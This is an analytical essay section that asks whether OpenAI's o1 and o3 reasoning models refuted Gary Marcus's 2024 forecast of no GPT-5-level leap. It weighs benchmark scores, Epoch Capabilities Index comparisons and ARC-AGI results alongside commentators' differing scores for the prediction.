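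Marcus could accept much of this and still be disappointed. Shortly before the release, he predicted in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5* that the model would "totally eclipse GPT-4" yet keep making stupid errors and hallucinating. He had taken nearly the whole text from his 2022 essay on GPT-4 and changed the name, but he stood by it. In August he complained that the old flaws remained and that GPT-5 was hardly ahead of its competitors, but both could be true even if GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4.

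None of this shows whether Marcus's forecast for 2024 was right, because GPT-5 arrived more than seven months after the deadline. Its lead over GPT-4 had built up over 29 months, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the progress came before the end of 2024. GPT-5 also wasn't the giant pretrained model that many people had in mind when Marcus made his forecast. Epoch researchers believe it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

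GPT-5's release showed that the name was a poor measure of progress. Marcus wrote that his most deeply wrong prediction was that OpenAI would save "GPT-5" for something truly remarkable. In hindsight, Wildeford thought o1 would have best suited the name, while Obsolete made a similar case for o3. OpenAI had unveiled both models in 2024.

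## Whether o1 was the leap that Marcus ruled out

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The full o1 reached paying ChatGPT users on 5 December, according to VentureBeat (2024), and developers got an updated version on 17 December. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December but did not release it until 16 April 2025. If one of these models was a massive advance, and Marcus meant GPT-5 only as an example of such an advance, his second prediction failed.

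### How o1 works

GPT-4 starts its answer at once and spends about the same computation on each word piece, whether the question is easy or hard. Users found that it often did better if they asked it to write out its working first.

With o1, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the working itself. It has published only an outline of its method, but in this kind of training the model generally writes many attempts at a problem, each with its working and a final answer. A checker then scores each attempt, for example by comparing the answer with the known solution or by running the code. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more probable, so over many problems the model picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler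 ones and try another approach when the current one was failing.

Before answering a question, o1 writes a long chain of thought. OpenAI hides the chain and shows users a summary. A developer can raise accuracy by using more compute to produce a longer chain, as well as by using more compute in training. In OpenAI's charts, o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose smoothly with each kind of compute. The compute axes were logarithmic, however, so returns diminished, as they do in pretraining.

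OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this method "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". Marcus based his forecast on doubts about larger models and more data, so he could have been right about those and still have missed an advance that came from a different method.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main model at the time, on three difficult tests. AIME is a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, GPQA Diamond consists of questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Codeforces runs programming contests. The first two rows show the share of problems solved with one attempt at each.

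| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

OpenAI produced these figures itself and, unless it said otherwise, let o1 use the maximum amount of compute per answer. The announcement's main text gives GPT-4o a slightly higher AIME score of 12%. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap. o1 reached 83% on AIME with a majority vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000.

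The o1 column describes a model that OpenAI had tested in September but that the public could not yet use. OpenAI (2024) reported that the version it gave developers on 17 December scored 79.2% on AIME and 75.7% on GPQA Diamond. Customers therefore had a model about as good as the one in the September charts by the time Marcus's deadline arrived.

### The size of the gain

Judging whether o1 was a massive advance requires comparing it with GPT-4 on a wider range of tests, which the Epoch Capabilities Index allows. The scores below all come from Epoch AI's September 2026 table.

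| Model | ECI | 90% range | Distance from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 112.95 | 105.08–117.63 | −13.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.19 | 120.78–130.06 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.16 | 124.33–136.92 | +9.0 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.00 | fixed by definition | +23.8 |

By these central estimates, o1 was further ahead of GPT-4 than GPT-4 was of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it covered about 69% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best 2024 model without reasoning training, covered about 38%.

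Nearly all of o1's gain came after Marcus posted his forecast. The highest score then was 126.51, for Claude 3 Opus, so the top score had barely risen in a year. By late June the record was 130, and six months later it was 142.67. Epoch fitted a straight line through the scores of the record-setting models without reasoning. For mid-December 2024 the line gives about 134, with a 90% prediction interval of 129 to 139, and o1 scored above that interval. Even GPT-4.5, which came out two months later, scored five points less than o1.

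The comparison with GPT-3.5 is less certain than the central estimates suggest. If GPT-4's true score were 127.8, which is well within its range, the steps from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to o1 would be equal. If it were higher, the first step would be larger. The choice of GPT-3.5 version favours Marcus, if anything, because two other versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo score 114.33 and 118.21, closer to GPT-4's score, and using either would make o1's gain look bigger by comparison.

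A more serious problem is that the comparison starts from GPT-3.5, while people who expected a GPT-5-sized leap usually had the whole step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in mind. The September table has no model from the GPT-3 era, but an older table from Epoch AI includes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Scores from the two tables aren't interchangeable, but within the older one, GPT-4 is 21.2 points above InstructGPT, and o1 is 16.5 points above GPT-4. By that measure, o1's gain was about three-quarters of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. InstructGPT's score is uncertain, with a range of 80 to 112, so the fraction could be much smaller or somewhat larger.

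Equal gains on the index also may not be equally useful. In Epoch's formula, each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. If GPT-4 scored 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, GPT-3.5 Turbo should score 26% and o1 79%. Whether the improvement from GPT-4 to o1 matters more than the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 depends on what people want to do with the model.

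### Whether the gain was general

Marcus's later definition required a leap across the board, but o1's gains were uneven even within a single science test. OpenAI reported that accuracy on the physics questions in GPQA Diamond rose from 59.5% for GPT-4o to 92.8% for o1. In chemistry it rose from 40.2% to 64.7%, and in biology only from 61.6% to 69.2%.

OpenAI also asked human trainers to compare anonymous answers that o1-preview and GPT-4o gave to difficult, open-ended requests. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. According to the newsletter AI Sidequest, OpenAI's chart showed that o1-preview was slightly worse at writing and no better at editing. OpenAI's comparison is the clearest early evidence against a general leap because it came from the company selling the model. However, it covered only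 the preview, and OpenAI did not report the same test for the full o1.

o1 also made some gains outside technical subjects. Scale AI ranked o1-preview first for following precise instructions and for Spanish. One participant in the discussion with Habryka later tested o1 pro mode on Connections, the word game Marcus had used in April 2024 as evidence of a plateau, and reported a great improvement. OpenAI sold this mode, which uses more compute on each answer, as part of a $200-a-month subscription.

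o1 was also less impressive at mathematical research than at exam problems. Willison (2024) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who found working with o1 roughly like advising a mediocre graduate student, whereas earlier models had been closer to an incompetent one. Tao found that o1 could reach a correct solution with many hints but did not come up with the key ideas on its own. He saw a much smaller improvement than the AIME scores suggest.

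Epoch AI ran a broader test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted several kinds of curve to the earlier data for four measures of progress and checked which best predicted the later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

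The fourth measure, an index built from the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch suggested that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

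Epoch cautioned that the three accelerating measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check automatically. Marcus had given a similar explanation on the day o1-preview came out, that o1 did best where synthetic data was easy to produce. Under either explanation, we would expect large gains in some fields and small ones elsewhere, which is the pattern in OpenAI's preference test. O1's lead on the ECI may therefore overstate how much better it was in other fields.

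The timing also fits reasoning models imperfectly, since Epoch's older analysis dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Epoch could not separate the effects of several changes that came close together, including more compute for each answer and heavier reinforcement learning.

### Whether reinforcement learning added new abilities

Some researchers think this training may not teach a model anything new, but only make it more likely to use abilities it gained in pretraining. Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems. But in *ProRL*, Liu,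 Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer, and it solved some problems that the original never solved in any of its attempts. Both groups used far smaller models than o1, so neither result settles whether o1's training taught it anything new.

Even if GPT-4o already had o1's ability, its users had no easy way to reach it, so the question matters less for Marcus's forecast than it might seem. A customer who needs one correct answer gains little from a model that produces it among hundreds of wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1 scored 74.4% with a single answer.

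Reasoning models have since become standard, and Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as one. The top model in its September 2026 table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores nearly 20 points higher than o1. OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini from its service for developers and marked o1 for retirement.

### The two versions of o3

Habryka relied on o3 more than on o1. The most striking result in o3's December announcement was on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reports that GPT-4 had solved 2% of them and o1-preview 21%. The new model solved 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

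The next day, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus agreed that the best results were "truly impressive". But he pointed out that OpenAI had chosen what to show, that almost all of it was mathematics, programming and puzzles, and that hardly anyone outside the company had been able to test the model. He also cited an estimate of $1,000 per use. He argued that if o3 had been robust across most problems, "they would have called it GPT-5".

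Marcus's complaints about the demonstration were sound, but his argument from the name assumed that OpenAI would save "GPT-5" for something remarkable. He later admitted that this assumption was a mistake.

In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus added that OpenAI had trained o3 on public examples of the ARC puzzles and had not made this clear in its video. The company's chart also left out a result from MIT researchers that fell about halfway between o1 and o3, which made the jump look larger than it was for the field as a whole.

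Habryka argued that o3's December scores were in line with those at its release, so OpenAI must have largely finished training it in 2024. Another participant objected that the model tested in December was not the one released. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) supports the objection. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, was tuned for chat and products, and came with less compute per answer. It solved 41% of the puzzles at its low setting and 53% at medium, compared with 76% and 88% for the December model.

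Less compute and less direct training on the puzzles could account for much of the drop, so the released model was not necessarily worse overall. But o3's ECI of 147.06 isn't evidence of what existed in December, because Epoch measured it on the April release. Outsiders know the December model only from a handful of benchmarks that OpenAI selected. The case against Marcus is stronger if it rests on o1, which people could use before the end of the year.

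### How people scored the second prediction

Habryka gave the prediction no points. He called the rise of reasoning models the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, and he thought it didn't matter whether customers could use o3 yet. The ECI supports his view of the advance's size if the standard is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but less so if it is the full step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

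One participant thought the total progress of 2024, from GPT-4 Turbo to o1, o3 and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was comparable to the jump from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He doubted, though, that reasoning models would generalise far beyond subjects with checkable answers. He called the prediction mostly false and suggested giving it 0 to 0.2 of a point. Habryka, who had given it zero, said 0.2 would also be fine, so his own score was less firm than it looks.

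Marcus, who used GPT-5 as his standard, said the zero annoyed him more than anything else in Habryka's critique. One participant thought the words "no massive advance" mattered more than the name "GPT-5", but still considered half credit reasonable because one part of the two-part prediction had come true. Half credit would raise Habryka's total from 3.25 to 3.75.

A sceptic in the same discussion denied that reasoning models were a major advance. He argued that a better pretrained model improves every technique built on it, and that reasoning training does not. In his group's work, the new models had failed in much the same ways as the old ones. He suspected that OpenAI had released them because it had no impressive pretrained model to show investors. His claim about motives is speculation, but his experience fits the evidence that the gains were concentrated in particular fields.

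If Marcus had limited the prediction to gains from larger pretraining, as another participant suggested, o1 would not have counted against it. ECI scores support this narrower prediction. By the end of 2024, the best model without reasoning scored nine points above GPT-4. That gain was smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and less than half the step from InstructGPT in the older table.

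In January 2025 Marcus called o3 "a real advance in some domains beyond GPT-4", but said it was probably not the leap people would expect from the name GPT-5. When he reviewed the seven predictions a few days earlier, he had allowed a possible exception for o3 but none for o1, which customers were already using.
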